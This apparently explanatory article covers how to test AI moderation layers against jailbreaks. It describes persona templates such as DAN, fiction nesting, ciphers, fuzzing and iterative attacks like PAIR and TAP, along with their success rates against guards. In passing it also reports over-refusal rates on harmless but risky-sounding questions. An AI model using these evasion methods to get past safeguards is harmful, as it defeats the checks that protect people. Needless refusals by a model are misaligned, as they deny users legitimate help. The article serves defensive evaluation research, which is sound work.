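# Testing input moderation layers against template-based jailbreaks

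## Jailbreak templates, moderation layers and what durability means

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Developers train models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or help with a chemical weapon, and the models usually do refuse when someone asks plainly. Soon after the first public chatbots appeared, users found that they could get answers to the same requests by disguising them, for instance as part of a story or in a cipher. A jailbreak template is a reusable disguise into which anyone can insert any harmful request.

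Companies have responded to jailbreak templates partly with better training and partly with moderation layers, which are checks or instructions placed around a model to stop harmful requests or answers. To test a layer, an evaluator takes plain harmful requests (the harmful goals) from a benchmark and puts them into known templates. The evaluator then sends the resulting prompts to the model that would answer them if nothing intervened (the target model), once with the layer and once without. The results are easy to misread.

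### Why a disguise works

The standard explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two weaknesses in safety training. One is "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction, and the model sometimes answers.

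The other weakness is "mismatched generalization". A model's safety training covers much less ground than the varied text it learns from beforehand. The model therefore learns languages, formats and encodings in which it was never trained to refuse. It can interpret a request disguised in one of these, but its refusal training does not carry over.

Wei and colleagues built attacks on these two ideas and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts, including all 32 taken or adapted from the developers' own safety testing. When they reversed the instructions in one attack, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers, which suggests that the attack had worked because of what the instructions said, not merely because the prompt was odd. Those models are long out of date, but the explanation has held up better. Wei and colleagues argued that a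 safety mechanism has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because attackers will otherwise use abilities that the model has and the mechanism lacks. A small moderation filter in front of a large model is exposed to this problem.

### Why reuse matters more than luck

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested this by sampling ten answers to each jailbreak prompt and scoring each answer for harmfulness. Most prompts got the same score every time, but for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the bottom of the scale to the top. A screenshot of a single success is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

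*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, defines a "universal jailbreak" as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific answers. The study considers a non-expert attempting a long technical process, such as making a weapon, who has dozens of questions and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A single answer is of little use to this person, but a universal jailbreak in effect gives them a model without safeguards. Any template could be universal in this sense, but not all are, so each needs to be tested on many goals.

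Reuse also helps the defender, because a wrapper that thousands of people copy keeps appearing in the same form, and a filter can learn to recognise it.

### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a user puts a harmful goal into a template that presents it as fiction, then sends the result to a chatbot with every kind of layer switched on.

The prompt first reaches an input guard, which either blocks it or lets it pass. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that an input guard works even when the defender has no access to the target model's internals, and that it stops a bad request before the model generates an answer, but that it can judge only the input. If the template hides the goal well, the guard may miss it. One response is intent analysis (IA), a moderation step that states what the user is really asking for before the system answers or refuses. *SoK* (Wang, Ji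 and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of such guardrails, explains that IA assumes a jailbreak always aims at a harmful output, however elaborately the prompt disguises it.

The system may next modify the input, by rewriting the prompt or adding a safety reminder to the model's standing instructions. This stage uses the same information as the input guard but gives no verdict, so its effect depends on how the target model responds to the change. In *SoK*, another survey with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a safety reminder against an attack that relies on persuasion. The reminder cut the attack's success by about 94% on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and by about 1% on the comparable Mistral 7B.

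The target model then receives the resulting prompt. It may still refuse, because its own training is also a defence. A defender who runs the model can also monitor its internal activations at this point, which an outside tester normally cannot do.

If the model answers, an output guard reads the answer, usually together with the prompt, before the user gets it. This guard can catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent, but waiting for the answer adds delay. Sharma and colleagues reduced the delay with a guard that scores the text as the model produces it and cuts it off partway. In their trial, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to happen because the system kept sending up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the guard had flagged the answer. Testing the guard alone would not reveal such a fault.

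Whether the output guard also sees the prompt matters a good deal. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another that read answers in isolation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got past this pair, so they built a single classifier that reads each answer alongside its prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one, roughly half the rate.

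For the user's request to succeed, every guard must let it through and the target model must still produce the harmful answer. Wang and colleagues write this as a joint condition. When an attack fails, therefore, testers cannot tell from the final outcome which stage stopped it.

### Attack success rate and retained share

Someone or something has to decide whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. This judge may be a rule, a model or a person. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which the judge finds a success. To measure what a layer adds, compare two such rates:

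retained share = ASR with the layer ÷ ASR without it

In an invented example, a tester puts 100 harmful goals into a template, which succeeds on 80 of them without the moderation layer and 8 with it. The ASR falls from 80% to 8%, so the retained share is 8 ÷ 80, or 10%. Xu and colleagues use the defense success rate, which is the fall in ASR divided by the original ASR, here 72 ÷ 80, or 90%. It equals 100% minus the retained share.

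Reporting only the attack success rate (ASR) with the moderation layer in place is not enough, because a low figure could mean either that the layer stopped the attack or that the attack already failed against the bare model. Wang and colleagues' results include an example of each, both on Llama 3 8B with 100 goals. LLM-Fuzzer, which generates variants of human-written templates, succeeded on 49% of the goals against the bare model and on none with an input guard called WildGuard. AutoDAN, which evolves its disguises automatically, succeeded on 2% of the goals both without a guard and with Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier. Llama Guard let 48% of the AutoDAN prompts through, but the target model refused nearly all of them by itself. A reader who saw only the guarded figures, 0% and 2%, would conclude that both guards had worked well.

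The table lists these cases with some others. The guarded rates for CipherChat, a cipher-based attack, are calculated from the reductions that Xu and colleagues report.

| Attack and layer | Target model | ASR without layer | ASR with layer | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | – | 80% | 8% | 10% |
| LLM-Fuzzer, WildGuard on prompts (Wang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 49% | 0% | 0% |
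| AutoDAN, Llama Guard on prompts (Wang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| CipherChat, Llama Guard (Xu and colleagues) | Mistral 7B | 68% | 7% | 10% |
| CipherChat, Llama Guard (Xu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 20.5% | 16% | 78% |
| ActorAttack, SmoothLLM (Wang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 22.7% | 89.3% | 393% |

The two CipherChat rows use the same attack and the same guard, but the retained share is 10% on one model and 78% on the other. The retained share depends on the combination of attack, layer and target model, so quoting it as a property of the layer alone would be misleading. The bottom row tests SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in copies of the prompt, against ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation. ActorAttack succeeded about four times as often with the defence as without it. A retained share can therefore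 exceed 100%, meaning that adding a layer can make an attack more likely to succeed.

The ratio is also unreliable when an attack rarely succeeds on the bare model. If the attack never succeeds there, the retained share is undefined. If it succeeds on 2 goals out of 100, one more or one fewer success with the moderation layer in place changes the retained share by 50 percentage points. Reports of a retained share should therefore include both success rates and the number of goals. The comparison is fair only if the goals, target model, judge and number of attempts stay the same.

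### Three senses of durability

People who say that a template "still works" may mean any of three things.

Durability may mean that a jailbreak template still works after a moderation layer is added. To test this, the tester keeps the target model fixed and switches the layer on and off. The natural measure is the share of the template's success that remains with the layer on.

A jailbreak may be called durable because it still works on newer models, with no added moderation layer involved. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released from 2023 to 2025. GPTFuzzer, which mutates ready-made templates, succeeded on 92.5% of attempts against GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 1% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and sets it inside an apparently harmless task, fell only from 83% to 79.5% between the same two models. But GPTFuzzer still reached 88.5% on DeepSeek-V3, which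 is far newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a model's release date alone is a weak guide to whether an attack will work on it.

Tests of more recent models support this. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful goals, using an attack tool his own laboratory built. Fixed disguises, including encodings and role-play, succeeded on 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. But the newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst on the two other attack families that all three models faced, with 8.19% of attempts succeeding, compared with 2.72% for its predecessor. Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so the increase is more certain than its size.

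The remaining sense of durability concerns time. A provider can retrain a filter without changing the product's name, so a template that worked in spring may fail in summer on what looks like the same system. Results about a live service therefore need to include the date of testing. Sharma and colleagues designed their classifiers for such updates. They generate the training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so the company can revise the list and train again.

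These senses are easy to confuse on a commercial service, where the model and its filters may change together. If a template worked last year and fails today, an outsider usually cannot tell whether a change to the model or to the filters stopped it.

### What the dispute is about

Some researchers and developers hold that moderation layers make known templates largely obsolete, and they have good numbers to support this. The system built by Sharma and colleagues refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from its training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. If every attempt that wasn't refused counted as a success, which is generous to the attacker, the ASR would have fallen from 86% to under 5%, a retained share below 6%. Cunningham and colleagues had human testers attack a later system for more than 1,700 hours, and none found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as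 detailed as those of an unprotected model. Franco found tiny success rates for fixed disguises even without modeling the extra filters and monitoring of a production service.

Critics reply that tests on known templates are weak evidence of how well a system resists a determined attacker. Defenders can train on published templates, as Sharma and colleagues did with known jailbreaking techniques, so a good score on familiar attacks partly reflects that training. Attackers who revise their prompts after each refusal do much better. The strongest such method in Franco's study succeeded on 8.5% of goals against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside their bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of their system, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain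 Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that the strongest current attack on deployed classifiers evades them almost perfectly and barely reduces the model's ability.

Both claims can be true, since one is about people who copy an attack and the other is about people who invent one. The evidence for the first is strong, at least for fixed disguises and well-built layers, but it does not carry over to the second. The remaining disagreement is about how valuable delay is. Testers needed 27 hours on average to find each universal jailbreak in Anthropic's older system, and 100 hours to find the only one in its first replacement. A defender can fairly call that progress, but a critic can answer that somebody has to put in the 100 hours only once, because once a successful attack is published, everyone else can use it as a template until the filter blocks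 it.

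## Choosing the layer: how intent analysis works and how it differs from a filter

Before testing old templates against "intent analysis", an evaluator has to find out which mechanism the term refers to. In the original method, the target model describes what the user seems to want, then answers with that description in its context. Other developers use a separate model that can block the prompt, train the target model to check itself, or look for signs of harmful intent in the target model's activations.

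### One model, two passes

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced the original method in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, which appeared at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in January 2025. They reasoned that an elaborate disguise draws a model towards the story and away from the harmful question inside it, so their method makes the model state the question before it answers. This takes two added instructions and no training.

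In the first pass, the system puts an instruction in front of the user's message. The instruction asks the model to identify the essential intention of the query, with attention to safety, ethics and legality, and tells it not to answer yet. It also fixes the opening words of the reply, which keeps the model on the task. In symbols:

R_st1 = LLM(P_sys, I_rec ⊕ P_usr)

LLM(…) is the text that the model generates from the inputs in brackets. P_sys is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. P_usr is the user's prompt, which in an attack contains both the template and the harmful goal. I_rec is the instruction to recognise the intention, and ⊕ joins two texts end to end. R_st1 is the stage-one response, which should state the intention.

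The second pass continues the same conversation with one more instruction, I_ct. It tells the model to answer the query now that it knows the intention, and to keep to its own safety rules:

R_st2 = LLM(P_sys, I_rec ⊕ P_usr, R_st1, I_ct)

R_st2 is the answer the user receives. Zhang and colleagues rely on what the model learned about safety in training rather than spelling out the safety rules, because they found that spelling them out added a lot of overhead for little benefit.

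Suppose a user wraps a request for a bank robbery plan in fiction. The first pass should produce a sentence saying that the user wants help robbing a bank, and the second pass should produce a refusal. But nothing compares that sentence with a list of forbidden requests, and no independent component can stop the prompt. The same model does the analysis and writes the answer. P_usr appears in both formulas, so the template is still in the model's context when it writes the final answer.

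A model can correctly state the intention behind a prompt and still help with it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on SAP200, a set of semi-automatically written jailbreaks. Several models recognised the intention nearly every time, yet their rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B-Chat. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how safe each model was to begin with.

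Despite its name, IA belongs with the layers that modify the input, such as safety reminders. These layers share a weakness that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reactivating Alignment*. Defences that use prompts to make a model more cautious remain open to attacks that tell the model to ignore them. A filter running on a separate model can also make mistakes, but the target model cannot override its decision.

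### The original results

Zhang and colleagues tested intent analysis (IA) on eight chat models, from the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM to GPT-3.5, against five types of attack: jailbreaks written by hand in online communities (a set they call DAN), SAP200, DeepInception (which nests a request inside layers of fiction), GCG (which appends a machine-optimised string) and AutoDAN. IA reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) across the models from 50.6% to 2.4%.

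These figures are historical, since every model in the test is now several generations old, and the authors noted that the method still needed validation on more advanced ones. The headline drop also depends heavily on the choice of models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 82.1% of the time on Vicuna-13B but only 4.0% of the time on GPT-3.5, where no defence could have lowered the rate by 48 points. Three of the eight models, including GPT-3.5, were not tested against AutoDAN.

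The most instructive comparison is with Input Check, a baseline in which the model checks only whether the prompt is harmful. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for DeepInception.

| Model | No defence | Input Check | IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 100% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 71.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 35.1% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90.0% | 53.0% | 0% |
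| Vicuna-13B | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0% |
| MPT-30B-Chat | 100% | 41.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-67B-Chat | 94.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |

On Vicuna-13B, asking whether the prompt was harmful (Input Check) did not reduce the attack's success, while asking for the prompt's purpose (intent analysis, or IA) stopped the attack entirely. A plausible explanation is that the model judged the harmless-looking story when it only had to answer yes or no, but had to look past the story to name a purpose. Vicuna-13B was the most extreme case, though. Input Check did as well as IA on Llama2-7B-Chat and slightly better on DeepSeek-67B-Chat.

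The Vicuna-13B baseline may also be unreliable. The paper gives two Input Check figures for that model on the DAN jailbreaks, 7.2% in one table and 53.9% in another. The second table uses a smaller sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Scoring is another weak point. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers to the DAN jailbreaks and checked its judgments against human annotators. For the other four attacks, they counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. That list includes words such as "illegal", which a model just told to consider legality may use even while it helps.

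### How much the stated intention matters

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the first pass gets the intention wrong, by replacing some or all of the stated intentions with a blank placeholder or random words. Performance got worse as the share of correct intentions fell. But even with every intention wrong, the ASR on the DAN jailbreaks stayed below 10%, far under the undefended rate.

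This result counts against the idea that IA works by seeing through the disguise. The IA paper suggests that much of the effect comes from the format of the exchange, and it cites research on prompting in which models benefited from worked examples even when the answers in the examples were wrong. The safety reminder in the second instruction may also help, but a reminder alone is not enough. Self-Reminder, a defence that consists of little else, cut the average ASR on Vicuna-7B from 79.0% to 48.0%, while IA cut it to 2.9%. The extra turn, the reminder and the correct intention each seem to contribute, but the experiments do not cleanly separate their effects. A low ASR under IA is therefore weak evidence that the model understood what the attacker wanted.

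It is also unclear how well models understand a prompt's intention. Most models in the study appeared to recognise more than 90% of the intentions in SAP200, but a reply counted as recognition if it began with the required opening phrase. The study reports that these replies did go on to identify the intention. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) reports less encouraging results for a plain intent extractor, which often repeated pieces of the disguise or caught only part of the intention. In one example, it found the topic of the request but missed the strategy. Evaluators who can log the first-pass text should read a sample of it themselves.

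The extractor may also receive too little text. Xu and colleagues note that when an attacker spreads a request over several messages, a defence commonly has to read the dialogue history to detect the intent. An IA step that receives only the latest message could accurately describe that message as harmless.

### What intent analysis costs

The second pass raised the average time on Vicuna-7B from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds per sample, an increase of about 70%. Input Check took 8.6 seconds, less than with no defence, presumably because the model does not have to write a long answer to a prompt it has rejected.

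Zhang and colleagues merged the two passes into one instruction, which cut the time to roughly that of an undefended model. On Vicuna-13B, one pass protected against SAP200 as well as two, with an ASR of 1.1% for both. On ChatGLM-6B, one pass only lowered the ASR from 45.8% to 39.0%, while two passes lowered it to 6.1%. A developer who reports using "intent analysis" may mean either version, so the evaluator needs to ask which.

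Another way to save money is to have a smaller model analyze the intention. When Vicuna-7B did the analysis for Vicuna-13B, the ASR on the DAN jailbreaks was 1.3%, compared with 0.6% when Vicuna-13B did its own. The larger model still receives the template along with the analysis and either answers or refuses, so the smaller model does not act as a filter.

IA can also make ordinary answers worse. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 general questions with those of an older OpenAI model. With IA, the win rate of Llama3-8B-Instruct fell from 78.8% to 69.6%, and that of DeepSeek-67B-Chat from 86.4% to 78.6%. Vicuna-13B improved slightly, from 71.4% to 73.5%. The IA paper concludes that the method does not significantly compromise helpfulness. That is fair for some models, but hard to reconcile with the nine-point loss on Llama3-8B-Instruct, which was among the better-aligned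 models tested. AlpacaEval also does little to test harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, where a cautious system is most likely to refuse wrongly.

### Separate guard models

An input guard decides whether a prompt is acceptable instead of leaving that decision to the target model. WildGuard, an open 7-billion-parameter model, labels whether a prompt is harmful and can also label whether an answer is harmful or a refusal. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a much smaller classifier that scores whether a prompt looks like a jailbreak or an injected instruction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer-written policy and the text to check, then reasons about whether the text breaks the policy.

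The line between such guards and intent analysis is blurry because a guard can analyse intent too. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard called SelfDefend, which can summarise a query's intent and then treat the word "No" in the output as a sign that the query is safe. Its question to the model resembles IA's first pass, but the system uses the output to decide whether to block the prompt. *SelfGrader* criticises guards that depend on generated words, since the decisive word may be missing or take a different form. The paper's own guard asks a model to grade the prompt on a scale of digits, once for malice and once for harmlessness, and computes a score from the probabilities the model assigns to each digit.

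Other developers have trained guards to reason before they decide. GuardReasoner writes out several reasoning steps and ends with a label. IntentionReasoner, from Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), analyzes both innocent and harmful readings of a prompt, then assigns one of four labels, from "completely unharmful" to "completely harmful". The system rejects prompts labeled "completely harmful". The guard rewrites borderline prompts to remove the harmful part, and the target model answers the rewritten version.

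Shen and colleagues compared these guards on 50 harmful goals and five attacks. The table shows the ASR on two target models, averaged over the attacks, and then the ASR for ReNeLLM alone on GPT-4o.

| Guard | Qwen2.5-7B, average | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, ReNeLLM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 40.0% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.8% | 6.8% | 26% |
| WildGuard 7B | 5.6% | 5.6% | 22% |
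| GuardReasoner 8B | 8.8% | 9.6% | 44% |
| IntentionReasoner 7B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% |

Most of the guards cut the average attack success rate to single digits, but ReNeLLM attacks got through far more often than that. GuardReasoner cut ReNeLLM's success rate only by about half. It let through twice as many ReNeLLM attacks as WildGuard, which does not reason at length, so reasoning did not help by itself.

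IntentionReasoner's lead needs independent confirmation. Its own developers ran the comparison, one goal changes a cell's score by two percentage points, and the judge was Llama Guard 3, one of the guards under test. On their wider benchmarks for detecting harmful prompts, Shen and colleagues also scored IntentionReasoner more leniently than the other guards. A conventional guard lost a point for any wrong label, but IntentionReasoner still got credit for labelling a harmful prompt borderline if WildGuard accepted the rewritten version. Its near-perfect scores on those benchmarks are therefore not comparable with the other guards' scores.

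The conventional guards do show a trade-off on those benchmarks. WildGuard missed fewer harmful prompts than Llama Guard 3 (5.6% against 37.1%) but wrongly flagged more harmless ones (20.4% against 7.2%). Reasoning guards also make such errors, and they add delay. GuardReasoner 8B generated an average of 292 tokens per prompt and IntentionReasoner 7B generated 231, all before the target model could start. IntentionReasoner's average fell to 184 when it rewrote only the prompts it classified as borderline harmful.

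### Models trained to check themselves

A developer who controls the target model's training can build the analysis into the model. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it responds. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) is closer to IA and fine-tunes a model to infer the intention behind an instruction before answering. These models resisted a wide range of attacks, but the benefit was limited when attackers had full access to the model's internals.

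In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reverse the order. Their model drafts a summary of the answer it would give, checks the draft against safety policies, and only then writes the reply that the user sees. They argue that a good disguise can hide the intention from even a strong reasoning model, but that the harm often becomes obvious once the model tries to answer. This directly challenges IA's premise that the model can find the intention in the prompt alone.

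The researchers, mostly at ByteDance, trained on about 80,000 examples and report that their models outperformed 13 other defences. They found that training on 500 examples gave comparable results. They conclude that methods applied only when the model is running, as IA is, are insufficient, because models haven't learned safety policies well enough to check against them reliably. Their trained models produce extra text on every query, though one variant is trained to skip the check on ordinary questions. In the basic version, the hidden draft may contain the harmful material, so a developer who exposes or stores the model's reasoning has to protect it.

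*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) notes that intent-aware defences typically need a special module or extra steps for each query. It explores training on trick questions instead, without any safety data, in the hope that a model that learns to spot hidden premises will also spot hidden intentions.

In all these designs, the layer is part of the model, so testers cannot turn it off. The fair comparison is with the same model before the safety training, but outsiders rarely have that version.

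### Reading intent from activations

A model may carry internal signs that a request is harmful even when it complies. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations at each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Disguises that changed a prompt's meaning or framing reduced the model's refusals by 41%, but the performance of the middle-layer classifiers by only 6%. The researchers take this as evidence that jailbreaks often succeed because later layers override a warning signal, but they add that the signal does not show that the model understands malicious intent.

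The guard combines the activations from several layers, chosen so that they do not all miss the same prompts, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" before the target model writes anything. It has fewer than 5 million parameters. Because it reuses computation that the target model performs anyway, it adds only about 50 milliseconds per prompt, far less than a second pass through the whole model would add.

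The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker than the abstract's accuracy figures suggest. Liu and colleagues trained the guard on 1,000 prompts derived from sexually explicit images and 1,000 descriptions of home scenes, which is an odd choice of training data for a guard meant to catch requests about malware. On the main jailbreak set, it reached 91% accuracy, compared with 72% for the best of three rival activation-based detectors. But from its description, this set appears to contain only jailbreaks, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score 100%. An attacker with full knowledge of the guard succeeded against it up to 58% of the time.

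InDe-LLM, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), addresses a weakness in earlier activation-based defences. Researchers had found a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to refusing, and a defender can push the model along it. But a harmless-looking wrapper shifts the whole prompt towards the harmless end of that direction, which hides the harmful part. InDe-LLM first separates the harmful component from the activations that ordinary prompts produce. If that component looks harmful, InDe-LLM changes the target model's behaviour by steering it to refuse. Across three models and ten attacks, Wang, Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 27.2% to 43.5% over earlier defences, with little degradation of ordinary use.

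Chen and colleagues combine activations with the idea that an answer reveals the intent behind a prompt. As the target model writes, their system repeatedly matches passages in the prompt with passages of similar meaning in the unfinished answer. The matching passages should contain the real request without most of the disguise. The system then measures how strongly the activations for these passages point in the refusal direction and stops the answer if the score is too high.

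On Mistral-7B, a weakly protected model, intent analysis reduced the attack success rate of GPTFuzzer from 90.3% to 2.7% and that of AutoDAN from 90.3% to 0.7%. The paper describes the rate of wrongful refusals as low, and on everyday questions it was 1.6%. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that sound risky, refusals rose from 1.7% to 24.7%. That is low compared with a rival defence, which refused 67.9% of the same questions, but a user whose work involves such topics would notice the increase.

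### Matching the test to the design

The table compares the designs. Its overhead figures come from different models and machines, so they show rough scale but can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design | What it reads | What it outputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA (Zhang and colleagues) | The prompt, then the model's own statement of its intention | An answer or refusal, with no separate verdict | A second pass, adding 7.1 seconds on Vicuna-7B |
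| Conventional guard (WildGuard) | The prompt, the answer or both | A label | Another model to run, and wrongly flagged prompts |
| Reasoning guard (IntentionReasoner) | The prompt | Reasoning, a label and sometimes a new prompt | About 230 tokens before the answer starts |
| Answer, then check (Cao and colleagues) | The prompt and a hidden draft | A checked answer or refusal | Training, plus extra text on many queries |
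| Multi-layer guard (Liu and colleagues) | Activations at several layers | Safe or unsafe | About 50 milliseconds, and access to internals |
| Steering (InDe-LLM) | Activations | A push towards refusal | Access to internals |
| Prompt-answer matching (Chen and colleagues) | The prompt, the unfinished answer and activations | Stop or continue | Access to internals, and more refusals of risky-sounding questions |

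If a guard outputs a label, a tester can run it without the target model on thousands of templated prompts and count exactly which ones it blocks. Intent analysis outputs no such label, so the tester has to run both passes on the target model and judge the final answers. The tester also has to repeat this work when the target model changes, because that model performs the intent analysis.

Much of the remaining choice depends on access to the target model. Someone who reaches it only through a commercial service can add IA or a separate guard, but cannot install anything that reads activations. Anyone running an open model can try every design in the table, though the evidence for activation-based guards comes from open models of at most 72 billion parameters and may not carry over to much larger systems.

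## Choosing the attacks: what each family does and which still work

Tests can show a moderation layer's benefit only if they use attacks that would succeed without it, so the results depend on the choice of attacks. Evaluators mostly use published attacks, which fall into a few families. The families differ in how much of the prompt stays the same across harmful goals, which determines what a layer would have to recognise.

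Attacks also differ in whether they use the target model's replies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call an attack static if it never uses those replies, and dynamic if it keeps querying the target and changes the prompt in response. An attack that has a language model rewrite the request once, without using the target's reply, still counts as static.

### Fixed personas

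DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is the best-known jailbreak template. It asks the model to play a character without rules, and the user only has to add a harmful goal. Developer Mode and AIM work in a similar way. The attacker reuses a fixed wrapper instead of searching for a new one, so a moderation layer only has to recognise that text or a close copy. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) note in *AutoJailbreak* that developers can easily counter such hand-written designs with further safety training.

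Some researchers use "DAN" for the single persona, while others, including Zhang and colleagues in the original IA paper, use it for a collection of community jailbreaks. A layer said to "stop DAN" may therefore have stopped one famous prompt or a large and varied set.

Persona attacks can also succeed after a particular wording stops working. Timm and colleagues built their tests from 67 components, including role-play, most of them taken from public sources. They adapted the public prompts instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched the exact versions that circulated widely. The failure of a DAN prompt is therefore good evidence about that text but weak evidence about role-play in general.

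### Scenario nesting

Scenario nesting places the harmful goal inside a larger, innocent-looking task. DeepInception uses layers of fiction and largely the same scenario for every goal. ReNeLLM varies more because it has a language model reword the goal and then chooses a setting for it. CodeAttack presents the goal as a programming task, and SequentialBreak places it in a series of other requests.

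These prompts are mostly readable, so a filter that looks for strange characters or improbable strings catches few of them. The moderation layer has to separate the goal from the task around it and judge the goal by itself, which is the problem IA was designed to solve.

### Encoding and disguise

Encoding attacks change how the request is written. CipherChat holds the conversation in a cipher, ArtPrompt draws a sensitive word as ASCII art, and FlipAttack reorders the text. MultiJail translates the request into other languages, including some in which models have had little safety training. An attacker can apply these transformations mechanically to any harmful request without searching for a prompt that works, although a tester may try several versions.

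An attack that disguises a harmful goal works only if the target model can recover that goal. If it can't, it will probably reply with nonsense or go off topic. The judge then records a failed attack, even though neither the model's safety training nor the moderation layer stopped anything. Lu and colleagues left encoding attacks out of their comparison because not every model can interpret them. Testers who include them can first send harmless questions in the same encoding. If the target model can't answer those, testers can't learn anything about safety from its failure on the harmful ones.

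A small guard may be unable to read text that the target model can. The guard must either decode the prompt or treat anything it can't read as suspicious, which would also block people who send unusual text for innocent reasons. IA has an advantage in principle, because its analysis can use whatever the target model can decode.

Some attacks also get the model to encode its reply, so an output guard has to decode text too. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers to obscure both the prompt and the answer. All 28 were templates in the strict sense, applied mechanically without a language model.

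This seems to conflict with Franco's finding that fixed disguises almost never work on recent Anthropic models, but the two studies selected their attacks very differently. Franco ran a standard set of published disguises, whereas most of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards. That collection shows that experts still find ciphers useful, but not how often an ordinary cipher works. A tester who sees one well-known encoding fail shouldn't conclude that encoding attacks in general no longer work.

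### Template fuzzing

Fuzzing means bombarding a program with altered inputs until it fails. GPTFuzzer, which the later conference paper calls LLM-Fuzzer, applies this to jailbreaks. It starts from human-written templates, has a language model alter them, tries the new versions on the target model and keeps the most successful for the next round. FuzzLLM generates variants by combining parts of known jailbreaks.

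These attacks keep the slot for the harmful goal fixed and search for new wording and structure for the template around it. A filter that has memorised the original templates may miss these variants, so the moderation layer has to detect what they have in common. The search has little to build on if the target model already refuses every starting template.

### Iterative refinement

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), described in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), uses no template. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and tries again. The loop ends when an attempt succeeds or the query budget runs out.

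TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), introduced in *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), extends this to several lines of attack at once. In each round, the attacker model writes several variations, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, and the best-scoring prompts go into the next round. PAIR roughly corresponds to a single chain in this tree. On GPT-4 Turbo, allowing only one variation per round cut TAP's success from 84% to 48%. Removing the discarding step affected success less but nearly doubled the number of queries.

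Attacks in this family keep the harmful goal fixed but can change everything else. The moderation layer therefore can't rely on recognising a wrapper and has to identify the goal in new, fluent prose. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that this makes such prompts harder to detect than attacks built on fixed templates.

Popular templates were already failing on some models of 2023 and early 2024 that an automated search could break. Chao and colleagues compared PAIR, an automated search method, with ten of the most successful templates from a public jailbreak site. On GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 48% of goals and the templates on an average of 3%. On Gemini Pro, the figures were 73% and 17%. Claude 2 resisted both completely.

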